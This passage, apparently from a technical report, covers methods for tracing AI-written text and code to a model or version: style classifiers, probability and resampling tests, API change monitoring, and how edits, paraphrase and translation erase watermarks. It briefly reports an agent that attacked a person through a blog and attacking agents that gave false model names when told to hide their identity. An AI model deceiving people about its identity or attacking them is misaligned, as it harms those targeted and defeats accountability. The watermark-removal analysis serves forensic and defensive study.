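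The task itself can drown out these differences, since all programs that sort a list have much in common. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Fingerprints*, try to subtract the task. Their software turns a program into a list of 768 numbers, *h*. A second network estimates the part that depends on the task, *h*(task), and learns to give similar estimates for different models' solutions to the same task. The classifier sees only the remainder:

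*h*(model) = *h* − *h*(task)

Guo and colleagues trained a classifier on 91,804 solutions to programming puzzles in C, Go, Java and Python, with and without comments. They report reliable attribution across these settings. The four labels are DeepSeek, Claude, Qwen and ChatGPT, so the classifier can identify a model family or product but not a version.

Modarres and colleagues tested a similar subtraction on prose. They took the numbers that measure each answer's meaning and subtracted the average for all eight models' answers to the same prompt. With these features alone, accuracy rose from 30% to 49% on rewritten passages and from 26% to 53% on texts that combined sources. But the method requires the original prompt and an answer to it from every candidate model, and a third party rarely has the prompt.

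### Shared prompts and unsigned commits

A classifier can score higher in testing than it would on new tasks if its training and test data contain the same tasks. Bisztray and colleagues made their 4,000 questions from 300 templates, such as sorting a list of a given length with bubble sort, so each model answered about 13 questions per template. The researchers removed identical programs and set aside a fifth of the rest for testing, but they don't describe keeping programs from the same template together in either the training set or the test set. Their classifier may have learned how each model writes bubble sort, which would not help it identify the model behind an unfamiliar kind of program.

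Other tests suggest that the effect is modest. On 500 JavaScript programs for entirely new tasks, accuracy fell by one to two points. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Dietrich's classifier scored 0.996 when the training and test data shared political statements, 0.991 when they did not, and 0.978 on a separate set of new statements. Modarres and colleagues saw a larger drop, from 81.4% to an average of 75.5%, when they tested on a whole set of prompts left out of training. That drop is still much smaller than the one ATLAS showed on new model versions.

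Every program in the three code studies is a complete answer to one prompt, while a real commit often changes a few lines in a file that other people wrote. An agent may copy the names and layout already in the file, and many projects run a formatting tool that standardizes spacing and braces. In the earlier example of the login file, line 40 has about a dozen tokens, which leaves very little style to measure.

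The best samples for training a classifier to attribute unsigned commits would probably be signed commits from similar projects, because they contain real edits and the signature serves as a label. But the signature usually identifies the tool rather than the model version, and some signatures are false. The classifier might also learn the style of the people and projects that leave signatures on instead of the style of the model.

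### Telling one version from the next

Modarres and colleagues try to tell successive versions apart for a few pairs, which Ko and colleagues, Kikteva and colleagues, and Dietrich do not attempt in their prose tests. Each result below is for a choice between two models, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Pair | How they differ | Accuracy on prose |
|---|---|---:|
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | Later release, same size | 66.4% |
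| DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Flash 0731 | Dated update of the same model | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | New generation | 67.6% |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Size | 79.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Size and generation | 82.9% |
| Mistral Small 2501 and Mistral Small 3.2 | Two releases apart, same size | 94.4% |

The DeepSeek pair most closely resembles the case where a model's version changes but its public name does not. The classifier is right about two-thirds of the time on this pair, which is better than guessing but far too weak to identify a version from one article. The Mistral result shows that a new release can also change the style sharply, so an investigator cannot know in advance how hard it will be to tell a particular pair apart.

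The 97.56% result for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o suggests that closely related models may be easier to tell apart by their code, though those two models appeared about a year apart. Among the five OpenAI models in the JavaScript study, most of the confusion was between close variants, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. None of these studies compares GPT-4o before and after its April 2025 update, or any other pair of successive OpenAI updates under one name.

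Modarres and colleagues also made a series of very similar models. They trained a small set of additional weights for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on mathematics problems, then applied them at eight strengths from zero to full. Using word choice alone, the classifier could tell the adapted Llama models from the original 60% of the time on average, and the adapted Qwen models 70% of the time. When it compared models at neighbouring strengths, these figures fell to 52% and 57%. Several small updates could therefore add up to a detectable change even if no single update is detectable.

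A larger collection of texts makes a weak test much stronger. If a classifier is right two times in three and its errors are independent, the majority verdict on 25 texts is right about 96% of the time. This could help identify the model behind a website that published many articles from one model. It would not work for the blog of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, because the agent's operator switched between models. The classifier may also make the same error on texts about the same subject, which would make the majority verdict less accurate than this calculation suggests.

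### When the true source is not a candidate

Nearly all of these scores come from closed-set tests, in which the true source is always one of the candidates. An investigator usually faces an open set, where the source may be a person or a model that is not among the candidates. A closed-set classifier is wrong every time this happens. If 30% of artifacts come from outside the candidate list, a classifier with 95.4% accuracy on the rest is right about 67% of the time overall.

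A high probability from the classifier does not rule this out, because the formula only compares the candidates with one another. The scores 2, 1 and 0 gave the first candidate 67%. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 also give it 67%, although they may mean that the artifact fits all three candidates badly.

The C and JavaScript classifiers have no label for human authors, so they would assign a model's name to a program that a person wrote. An investigator therefore first needs separate evidence that AI was involved. MAABench does include human texts, and ATLAS can separate them from AI texts. Even when both the model version and the kind of text were new to it, ATLAS detected 97% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged 1% of the human ones.

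Adding an "unknown" label to a classifier does not ensure that it can handle text from a new model. Dietrich's classifier learned this label from texts by Qwen and Llama, and the unknown texts in the test came from the same two models. The result therefore shows that the classifier could recognise Qwen and Llama, but not what it would do with text from a model absent from its training data.

A classifier can also leave a text unattributed. For a version of ATLAS with three candidates (GPT, Claude and Gemini), Ko and colleagues rejected a text if none of the add-ons predicted it better than the plain Qwen model did. They tested this rule on Falcon3 and Granite 3.0, two models with no reported training on the output of any of the three families. It rejected 68% of Falcon3's texts and 75% of Granite's. ATLAS would still have falsely attributed the rest to one of the three families.

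### Models trained on other models' outputs

The rejection rule fails almost completely on many newer models, possibly because they resemble one of the three families. Distillation is one known cause of such resemblance. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", and the student can pick up the teacher's style along with its abilities.

Ko and colleagues checked this with six public models whose developers name the teacher. ATLAS attributed between 63% and 94% of each model's texts to the teacher's family. Two students of GPT models started from different base models, Qwen and Llama, and ATLAS matched both to GPT. Stylistic evidence can therefore point to the company whose model supplied the training data instead of the company that built the model being traced.

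They then ran the same test on widely used models with no confirmed teacher:

| Model | Closest of the three families | Share of texts | Texts rejected |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo | Claude | 93.8% | 0.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | GPT | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT | 90.6% | 0.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Claude | 85.2% | 0.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude | 84.7% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | GPT | 56.4% | 0.2% |

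These figures do not prove that any of the developers used distillation. The classifier could only assign texts to one of three families, and models can also become alike because they learn from the same websites, which now contain much AI-written text. Whatever the cause, if Kimi-K2.6 wrote a defamatory article, this version of ATLAS would probably attribute it to Claude, and the person defamed might pursue Anthropic for a text its models did not write.

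The resemblance can also change from one release to the next, so an investigator cannot assume that a new version resembles the same model its predecessor did. MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo was overwhelmingly closest to Claude, while MiniMax-M3 was split between GPT and Claude.

Attribution should improve if the list of candidates includes student models that resemble their teachers, because a student does not copy its teacher perfectly. Modarres and colleagues trained classifiers to separate three students from their teachers and reached 74.6% for a Llama pair, 77.9% for a Gemma pair and 99.6% for a Mistral pair. Each student came from the same model family as its teacher, so the figures may not hold for a student from another company.

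A longer list of candidate models is less likely to leave out the true source, but identifying the source is harder even when it is on the list. In the JavaScript study, the best classifier's accuracy fell from 93.6% with 10 candidates to 85.95% with 20.

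## Comparing an artifact with models that can still be run

A style classifier learns the general patterns in each model's writing in advance. If a candidate version can still be run, an investigator can also test it on the artifact. They can compute the probability that the version assigns to that exact text, or give the version the same task many times and check whether the artifact resembles the outputs.

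### Identifying a service and identifying the source of a text

The term "model fingerprinting" covers both identifying the model behind a service, such as the chatbot on a shop's website, and identifying the model that wrote a particular text. Most fingerprinting methods do the first. LLMmap, for example, sends an application eight chosen prompts, and a trained program works out the model version from the answers. *AdaptPrint* (2026) likewise defines black-box fingerprinting as relying only on queries to a model and its responses. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, call fingerprinting active when the tester chooses the prompts and passive when the tester sees only the answers to someone else's prompts. LLMmap needs answers to its own prompts, so a person who has only a finished article cannot use it.

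Questioning a service can still help to trace a text. Suppose a shop's chatbot promised a customer a refund that the shop does not offer, and the customer saved the reply. The customer may be able to find out which version the chatbot runs on now by sending it suitable prompts. That version is a good candidate for the source of the reply, but the shop may have changed models since then, so the customer still has to test the saved reply. Investigators can also use fingerprinting to check that a service used for comparison runs the version on its label.

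Outsiders may be able to influence what a still-active AI agent writes, even though they cannot question its model directly. Pasquini and colleagues built decoy computer services that made attacking agents write something, such as a record of a change, before giving them fake passwords. At some steps, the services also prompted the agents to name their model. The software used the name if it looked valid, and otherwise compared the writing with samples from known models. It picked the right one of 15 models about 90% of the time. Agents told to hide their identity gave false names, but their writing still helped identify them.

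A software maintainer could ask an agent to explain its proposed change in writing. But if the agent's operator switches between models, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, the explanation may come from a different model than the one that wrote the change.

### Computing the artifact's probability

The most direct test gives a candidate model the original prompt and then the artifact, one token at a time. At each position, the tester records the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. Adding the logarithms gives the log-probability of the whole text:

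ln *P*(text) = Σᵢ ln *p*(token *i*, given the prompt and the earlier tokens)

The tester repeats this with a second candidate and subtracts the second total from the first. A difference of 1.1 means the text is about three times as probable under the first model, because e^1.1 is about 3.

Suppose a user asks a model for a formal apology for a late parcel, and the resulting email begins "We regret the delay". Model A usually writes casually and model B formally, but A follows requests for a formal tone more closely than B does. The investigator does not have the prompt and guesses "Write an apology for a late parcel", leaving out the word "formal". The probabilities in the table are invented.

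| Token | A, real prompt | B, real prompt | ln A − ln B | A, guessed prompt | B, guessed prompt | ln A − ln B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| We | 60% | 40% | +0.41 | 20% | 40% | −0.69 |
| regret | 40% | 20% | +0.69 | 5% | 15% | −1.10 |
| the | 80% | 80% | 0 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| delay | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **+1.10** | | | **−1.79** |

Given the real prompt, the sentence is three times as probable under A as under B. The guessed prompt is missing one word, which reverses the ranking. The sentence is then six times as probable under B as under A, because formal wording is less probable under A without that word.

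With the right prompt, small differences per token add up over a long text. If the natural log-probability of A's texts is on average 0.02 per token higher under A than under B, a 300-token text favours A by a factor of about e^6, or 400, while a 40-token quotation favours A by a factor of only about 2.2. *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) gives a general rule for how the error rate falls with length. If the tester accepts missing a fixed share of A's texts, the chance of wrongly attributing a text by B to A shrinks roughly as e^(−*nD*), where *n* is the number of tokens and *D* is the average difference per token. With a wrong prompt, the average difference may favour the wrong model, and a longer text then makes the wrong answer look more certain.

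As with style classifiers, the true source may not be among the candidates. A tester can check a single candidate by comparing how improbable the text is under that model with how improbable the model's own texts usually are. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) proves that the errors of such a test fall exponentially with the length of the text, provided the alternative source is distinguishable from the candidate.

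Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, use a version of this check that is easy to compute. For each token, the surprise is −ln *p*, and the model's own probabilities give its expected value and variance. The score is

*z* = (total surprise − expected total) / √(sum of the variances)

Suppose a 200-token text has an expected surprise of 1.0 per token, with a standard deviation of 1.2. If the actual average is 1.3, the total is 60 higher than expected. The standard deviation of the total is about 17, so *z* is about 3.5. Mei and colleagues treat a score above 3 as atypical.

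The score also depends on the temperature, which outsiders rarely know. Mei and colleagues deal with this by finding the temperature at which a batch of 200 replies looks most typical overall, then counting the replies that still look atypical. This would not work for a single artifact, because fitting the temperature to it could make it look typical whichever model wrote it.

### Evidence on missing prompts

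Most published tests of missing prompts are about telling AI text from human text. *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text* (2024) reports that adding the original prompt raised the AUC of every detector tested by at least 0.1. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Glimpse* (2024), which used GPT-4 to score texts, detection accuracy ranged from 0.73 with an empty prompt to 0.97 with the best handwritten prompt. Two versions of one model usually differ less than AI and human writing do, so a poor prompt could reduce accuracy even more when the task is to identify which version wrote a text.

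A generic prompt can recover part of the lost signal. In *Once a Response, Always a Response*, Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) put a standard sentence before each text to present the text as an AI assistant's answer to a user. At a false positive rate of 1%, their method detected about 82% of AI texts, compared with 73% for the best other training-free method. But a generic sentence cannot restore a particular request, such as the one for a formal tone.

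### Access to token probabilities

Anyone with a model's weights can compute its exact token probabilities. For other models, access depends on the provider. According to Radvand and colleagues, OpenAI's Chat Completions API, Cohere's Chat API and Google's API for some Gemini models return token probabilities, while Anthropic's Claude API does not. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned token probabilities.

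Those services listed only the 5 to 20 most probable tokens. If the artifact contains a less probable one, the tester learns only that its probability was below the lowest on the list. When Mei and colleagues limited their own test to the 20 most probable tokens, the share of audits that detected a substituted model on long replies fell from 69% to 8%.

A tester can instead estimate hidden probabilities by having the model continue the text from each position many times. Radvand and colleagues found that 1,000 samples gave nearly the same results as exact probabilities in most of their settings. Taking 1,000 samples at each position of a 300-token artifact would require 300,000 short requests per candidate. Even then, a token with a probability of one in 10,000 would usually not appear in the samples. The API must also let the tester make the model continue a given text.

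### Sampling new outputs

In resampling, the tester gives a candidate model the prompt, collects many new outputs, and checks whether the artifact looks like one of them. This method doesn't require token probabilities.

One way to compare an artifact with a candidate model is by rank, as in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). An investigator could generate 100 answers with the candidate, score all 101 texts on some measurable property, and see where the artifact ranks. If the candidate wrote the artifact under the same conditions, all 101 ranks are equally likely, so the artifact has about a 4% chance of ranking in the top two or bottom two. Such a rank counts against the candidate, but a middle rank is only weak evidence for it, because texts from many other models could also rank there.

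Resampling works better when there are many artifacts. Canonne, Pote and Sarkar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models*, tested sets of programs written for the same task. Their tool, Anubis, draws new programs from the candidate model and groups the programs in both sets by their probability under that model. It then compares how many programs fall into each group and how often individual programs recur. With about 2,000 programs per task, Anubis distinguished sets in which at least 90% of programs came from the candidate from sets in which at most 30% did, with an AUC above 0.9. Anubis needs token probabilities as well as samples, and the tests used known prompts and small models. The method might suit a website that posts thousands of answers to one repeated prompt, but not a case involving a single faulty program.

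Subtracting the candidates' average answer to the same prompt, as Modarres and colleagues did, also helps distinguish closely related versions. For Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, it raised accuracy from 59.7% to 73.3% for a classifier that used only the meaning of the answers. Guessing would give 50%, so the two versions were still hard to tell apart.

An investigator who doesn't have the original prompt can ask a model to reconstruct one from the artifact. *DPIC* (2023) reports that, for texts by GPT-4 and Claude 3, outputs from a reconstructed prompt were closer in meaning to the original text than outputs from the real prompt. This similarity can be misleading, because a prompt derived from the artifact carries over details that the user never supplied. If the prompt includes an accusation that the original model invented, every candidate model may repeat it. A fairer test would use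 several plausible prompts that leave out the disputed passage, and give little weight to a ranking of candidates that changes with the prompt.

### Silent changes to a service

Running a version today helps only if the service still behaves as it did when it produced the artifact. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services from 10 providers for more than four months in 2025. Every hour, their software sent each service the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. These probabilities vary slightly even when the service hasn't changed, so the software compared averages over successive groups of 24 readings and flagged only unusually large shifts.

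It found 37 suspected changes on 29 services, or about 0.86 per service per year of observation. The rate varied by provider: Fireworks had nine suspected changes on 14 services, while OpenAI had none on 19. The number of false alarms among the 37 is unknown because the providers did not publish a full record of their changes. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. In a controlled test on 290 altered versions of five small models, the method distinguished altered models from unaltered ones with an AUC of 0.915.

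Most services do not return probabilities, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that uses only the output. It searches for prompts where two tokens have almost exactly the same probability of coming first in the response. At temperature zero, the unchanged service sometimes returns one and sometimes the other, but even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that the service returns the same token every time.

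When two outputs are equally likely, three samples will still all agree by chance a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore used five prompts where possible and required a shift to last at least four days. The method detected controlled changes with an AUC of 0.9. Over 23 days, it found eight lasting changes across 53 services. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of them, which occurred on 29 January 2026 when the company redirected the name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512.

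A service may also send only some requests to another model. Mei and colleagues simulated this by replacing 10% of Qwen3.8-27B's replies with replies from other models. Each audit used 200 requests. On 26 services that appeared to run the model they advertised, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. The table shows how often an audit detected the substitution.

| Substituted model | Replies of up to 30 tokens | Replies of up to 400 tokens |
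|---|---:|---:|
| Previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Another family, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

The previous release was the hardest to detect, although distinguishing it from the current one matters most for naming a version. Results for the same release also differed sharply between the two services. A service can therefore pass the audit while sending some requests to an older version.

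The two monitoring methods can detect a change in a service but cannot identify its cause, which could be new weights, a new system prompt or new server software. They also need readings from before the change, so someone who discovers a harmful article in June and wants to know how the service behaved in April would need records from someone who was already monitoring it then.

### When the original version cannot be run

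Even without a silent change, several things can make a later comparison impossible or misleading:

- **The provider has withdrawn the version.** Outsiders can then get neither new samples nor probabilities from it. For example, they cannot run the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.
- **The name now points elsewhere.** Someone who tested an old article on Together AI under the name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 in February 2026 would have been testing Ministral-3-14B.
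- **A router chose the model.** The investigator has to test every model the router could have used, and one conversation may contain replies from several of them.
- **The system prompt is unknown.** Mei and colleagues' audit flagged a Qwen service that added its own system prompt in 79% of tests on short replies and 99% on longer ones. A hidden prompt can therefore make the right model look like the wrong one.

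A provider could make some of these tests possible again by keeping old weights. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment does not let outsiders run a retired model, but Anthropic's staff could run the comparison, or the company could let an independent expert run it on its computers. Whoever runs it would also need the system prompt and sampling settings from the time. To reproduce Claude Code's behaviour on 18 April 2026, for instance, they would need the system prompt line that capped the length of replies.

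Goedecke (2026) argues in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* that a provider could not replace watermark detection by scoring texts under all its models. Too many people write text to which a model assigns high probability, and running every model on every submitted text would cost too much. His cost objection is about a free public service, and it matters less in a single serious case. Human writing could still be mistaken for a model's, so the test is more useful for choosing between versions once other evidence has linked the artifact to the provider.

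### Open-weight models

Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it years later, whatever its developer does. They can compute exact probabilities, try different prompts and temperatures, and let another expert repeat the test.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that can distinguish between copies of OLMo 2, an open model, that differ only in the order of the training data in roughly the last 1% of the main training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, 640 tokens of text gave a median *p*-value of 0.0014, meaning that text from an unrelated source would produce such a strong match about 14 times in 10,000. However, a quarter of the trials gave values above 0.06, so a single text of this length might not be enough to identify the copy that produced it. The text also consisted of many short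 passages, and the test had only two other copies for comparison.

An investigator cannot tell from open weights which model a hosting company ran. Of the 37 suspected changes in the 2025 monitoring, 34 affected services offering open-weight models. The host may also have compressed the weights or trained the model further, and without the altered copy, the investigator can test only the original.

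Developers' own labels can be wrong too. Pythia is a family of open models that researchers use to study training. The documentation for one of them, pythia-2.8b-deduped, says that duplicates were removed from its training data, but Kuditipudi and colleagues found very strong evidence (*p* = 10⁻⁶⁰) that the developers trained it on the version with duplicates. An investigator should therefore record a hash of the weights file they tested as well as the model's name, so that others can check that they are testing the same file.

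## Why edited and mixed outputs defeat attribution

Watermark tests, style classifiers and comparisons with candidate models depend on the exact wording of a text or program, which often changes between the model's reply and publication. A reporter may shorten an answer, an agency may translate it, or a programmer may rename the variables in a function. Most of these changes are innocent. Adobe gives the example of a company that asks a second model to rewrite a draft in the company's editorial style without changing the meaning. The second model replaces many of the words that carried the watermark, even though nobody is trying to remove it.

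樊 points out that records attached to a file survive rewording, but copying the text or converting the file can easily remove them. If a journalist copies a passage out of a signed file and then rewrites it, the copying may remove the record and the rewriting may remove the watermark.

### Light editing by a person

Suppose an editor changes some words in a watermarked text, and only a share *ρ* (rho) of the scored tokens keeps the mark. The excess of favoured tokens that the detector's *z* measures shrinks to *ρ* times its former size, while the chance variation stays about the same, so

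*z*(edited) ≈ *ρ* × *z*(unedited)

In the green-list example, a fully marked 200-token text has an average *z* of 4.2. If half the tokens lose the mark, the average falls to 2.1, below the threshold of 2.33 for a 1% false positive rate. Since *z* grows with the square root of the length, a half-marked text needs 800 tokens to reach 4.2.

Editing removes a watermark faster than it changes the text, because the detector scores each token using the tokens just before it. Changing one token therefore also randomises the scores of the next few. If each score depends on a token and the four before it, the mark survives at a position only when all five are unchanged. When an editor changes 25% of the tokens at random, only about 24% of positions (0.75⁵) keep the mark.

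OpenAI measured how well its textGrain watermark survives when synonyms replace some words in 400-token passages. Both 樊 and Dolejš (2026), in *OpenAI zavede vodoznaky pro AI text, neprůstřelné však zdaleka nejsou*, report the results. The table compares these results with the five-token illustration.

| Words changed | Positions intact in the illustration | Detection rate it implies | Detection rate OpenAI measured |
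|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 92% (taken from the test) | 92% |
| 10% | 59% | about 45% | 66% |
| 25% | 24% | about 7% | 17% |

The illustration assumes *z* is normally distributed around its average and overstates the loss. If each score depended on three tokens in total, the implied rates would be about 65% and 23%, closer to OpenAI's results. This does not establish how many tokens textGrain uses, because some passages leave the model more freedom than others and a replaced word may span more than one token.

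A replacement can also match the key by chance. 机器之心's *给ChatGPT打水印的人，是「统计学诺奖」得主苏炜杰* (2026) gives an example in which textGrain's key puts "warm" and "calm" in one group and "cold" and "sunny" in another. A token's score depends only on its group, so replacing "warm" with "calm" would leave that token's score unchanged, though it could change the scores of the tokens after it.

The position of the edits also matters. If an editor rewrites a single block of 100 tokens in a 400-token text, only that block and the four tokens after it lose the watermark, which leaves 296 tokens, or 74%, intact. Rewriting the opening paragraph therefore does much less damage to the watermark than changing a few words in every sentence.

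A provider could make its watermark more resistant to edits by basing its key on fewer preceding tokens. Li Chen and Kim tested a scheme whose score depends on pairs of neighbouring tokens, so a random change to 25% of the tokens would leave 0.75² = 56% of the pairs intact. With at least five non-overlapping word groups, every watermarked text scored higher than every unwatermarked one. But the watermark made the text less natural. With seven groups, perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, rose from about 3.8 to 4.2. Short sequences also recur more often than long ones, so a key based on them favours the same choice more often.

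Editing would damage a version code more than it damages the evidence that a watermark is present. In the earlier five-bit example, each bit gets about 40 votes in a 200-token text, and 65% of the votes are right. If editing removes the mark from half the positions, only 57.5% of the votes are right. The detector reads each bit correctly about 83% of the time, but it reads all five correctly only about 39% of the time, down from 87% before the edits. An edited text may therefore still show which provider's model was involved after its version code becomes unreadable.

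Editing disrupts comparisons with candidate models in a different way, because the editor's words can be very improbable under the model that wrote the rest. Suppose an editor replaces 20 of a text's 200 tokens, and each new token has a surprise of 6 (a probability of about 0.25%) instead of 1. The total surprise rises by 100, nearly six standard deviations in the earlier example. A test of whether the text is typical of a candidate would then reject the model that wrote the original.

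Style classifiers use habits found throughout a text, so changing a few words should affect them less. But ordinary copy-editing removes some of those habits, such as a model's formatting and stock openings, and Modarres and colleagues' classifier became noticeably less accurate without them.

### Paraphrase

A paraphrase changes wording throughout a text, so few runs of five tokens may survive it. Rijo reports that textGrain's signal mostly disappears when someone rewords or translates the text. 樊 reports that OpenAI lists rewriting, translation and cutting as possible causes of a missed watermark, but gives detection rates only for synonym replacement. The fall to 17% therefore does not measure the effect of paraphrase or translation.

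Other research is more encouraging for long texts. Adobe reports that follow-up work by Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that a watermark could survive paraphrasing by people and machines, although confident detection sometimes required much more text. If a paraphrase leaves 20% of the positions intact, for example, a detector needs 25 times as much text to reach the same score. A green-list watermark with a *z* of 3.0 in 100 unedited tokens would need 2,500 paraphrased tokens, roughly the length of a magazine feature. A paraphrased quotation would contain almost no detectable evidence of the watermark because it is so short.

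Paraphrasing also weakens stylistic evidence, but not as completely. When Modarres and colleagues' classifier had to choose among eight models, it was still correct for more than half of the paraphrased answers. Patterns of argument may survive paraphrasing better than style does, as Kikteva and colleagues' study of reasoning networks suggests. A paraphrase also keeps the original's factual claims, including false ones. However, a false claim is weak evidence of which model wrote the text, because several models may invent the same one.

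### Translation

Translation removes nearly all of the original watermark because it replaces nearly every token. Only names, numbers and quoted terms are likely to stay the same, and these carry little of the watermark because the model had little freedom in choosing them.

If a watermarked model translates the text, it adds its own mark, but that mark may be weak. Intento, a translation company, argues that the source text fixes the content and a glossary often fixes the terminology, so the model only occasionally gets to choose a synonym or clause order. Translation engines also run at or near a temperature of zero, which removes the randomness that some watermarks need. A short translated notice could easily test negative for both the model that wrote it and the model that translated it, though a long, freely translated article could still test positive.

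Suppose ChatGPT writes a defamatory article in English with a textGrain watermark, and a website uses Claude to translate it into French. OpenAI's detector would probably find nothing in the French article. Anthropic's might correctly find Claude's mark, but the defamation came from ChatGPT. Stylistic analysis is of limited help, since Modarres and colleagues' classifier transferred badly from English to Persian, and a translation also reflects the translator's style. The investigator's best option is to find the English original, which may still be online, and test that.

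### Excerpts inside human writing

Copying a passage out of a longer text does little damage to its watermark. In a 40-token excerpt, only the first four tokens lose some of the words their scores depend on, but the remaining 36 are too few to detect the watermark. A provider may not have to mark a reply that short, because the EU's code of practice on marking AI content excludes text of fewer than 200 tokens, according to United Nations University.

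A longer excerpt can also go undetected when a person wrote the rest of the document. If a document of *n* tokens contains *w* marked tokens, its score is the score for the excerpt alone multiplied by √(*w*/*n*). In the green-list example, 400 marked tokens have an average *z* of 6.0 by themselves. The average falls to 3.0 in a document of 1,600 tokens, 1.9 in one of 4,000, and 1.1 in one of 12,000.

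Testing the excerpt separately would restore the original score, but the investigator may not know where the model's text begins and ends. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, a watermark developed at Meta, present a search for it:

1. The software divides the document into overlapping windows of 50, 100, 200 tokens and so on, each starting half a window after the previous one.
2. It adds up the watermark scores in every window and runs a full statistical test on the highest-scoring ones.
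3. It picks out the most significant window, sets those tokens aside and repeats the search on the rest, up to five times.
4. It compares the results for the whole document, the best single window and the combined windows, and reports the most significant.

Some windows in any long text will score high by chance, so the software has to correct for the number of places it looked. An 8,000-token document has about 640 windows. There are about 43 million ways to choose three of them and 880 billion ways to choose five, so the software needs much stronger evidence to flag scattered pieces than to flag a single block.

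Sander and colleagues tested this by placing 400 watermarked tokens in unmarked Wikipedia text. A test of the whole document was not significant at the 1% level once the document exceeded about 4,000 tokens. The search still found a single block in 12,000 tokens, and a result that strong had less than a 1 in 10,000 probability of occurring by chance. In an 8,000-token document, the search also detected the watermark when the 400 tokens were split into two or three pieces, but detection was much weaker with five pieces of about 80 tokens each. The researchers had chosen sampling settings that strengthened the watermark, so detection would probably be worse in an ordinary article.

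They also give a rough rule for when the search should work. Let *μ* be the average score of a marked token, on a scale where unmarked tokens average 1, and let *y* be the number of pieces. The search needs roughly

*w*(*μ* − 1)² > *y* log₁₀ *n*

With 400 marked tokens and a *μ* of 1.2, the left side is 16. For an 8,000-token document, the right side is 11.7 for three pieces and 19.5 for five, which agrees with the experiment.

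The minimum window of 50 tokens is still longer than many harmful statements. A window that contains a 40-token quotation also contains at least ten tokens of surrounding text, which may account for most of its score. Once the software has detected a watermark in the document, it can mark likely boundaries down to the sentence level. It drops the corrections for multiple searches in this step, so the document's false positive rate does not apply to each highlighted sentence.

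### Estimating how much of the mark is left

An investigator might instead want to know what share of a text came from a model. 机器之心 reports that Weijie Su, textGrain's corresponding author, worked on estimating the watermarked share of mixed texts before joining OpenAI.

In the green-list example, 400 tokens would include about 200 green tokens by chance alone and about 260 with a complete watermark. If the detector counts 230, the estimate is that about half the mark is present. Chance typically moves the count by about ten tokens, so the 95% range for the share of the mark present is about 17% to 83%. The tester also needs to know how strong the mark would have been without edits, which depends on how much freedom the model had in choosing tokens.

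Even an exact estimate would measure how much of the watermark survives, which may differ greatly from the share of the text that a model wrote. An estimate of one half could mean that a person wrote half of the article in a separate block, or that a model wrote all of it and an editor then changed 13% of the tokens at random (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5).

### Refactored and reformatted code

Refactoring reorganises a program's code without changing what the program does, so it tends to preserve a flaw while removing the evidence of where the flaw came from.

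Code has a weaker watermark even before editing, and refactoring can spread small changes evenly through it. Suppose each score depends on a token and the four before it, and a programmer renames a variable that appears once every five tokens. Four-fifths of the tokens stay the same, but every score now depends on a changed token, so the whole watermark is lost. The same number of changes at random positions would leave about a third of it (0.8⁵). A formatting tool that changes one token at the start of each 12-token line would leave seven of every 12 scores intact. Deleting comments removes the part of the program where the model had the most freedom in its wording.

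Style classifiers cope better with these particular changes. Tihanyi and colleagues' classifier lost only about two percentage points to renaming, which does not change a program's structure. That result does not measure the effect of structural edits, such as splitting one function into three, merging duplicated code or replacing a loop with a library call.

An investigator may do better to test the code as it was before refactoring. Git keeps earlier versions, so the investigator can go back to the commit that first introduced the flaw. Later changes also leave any trailer on that commit intact. This works less well if a squash merge combined the original commit with later ones before the code was published. If refactoring edits a block, the block also no longer matches the content hash in a record such as Cursor's Agent Trace.

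### Text that has passed through several models

When a second model revises a draft, it generates every token again, including those it copies. When it is copying, the next token is nearly certain, so its watermark can barely affect which token is chosen. The second model's watermark therefore appears mainly in the words that the model changes, and those changes weaken the first model's watermark.

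The table shows how this affects a 400-token text if models A and B come from different providers, both watermarks are as strong as the green-list example and use four preceding tokens, and B's changes are random.

| Tokens that B changes | Average *z* for A's mark | Average *z* for B's mark | Likely result at a threshold of 2.33 |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
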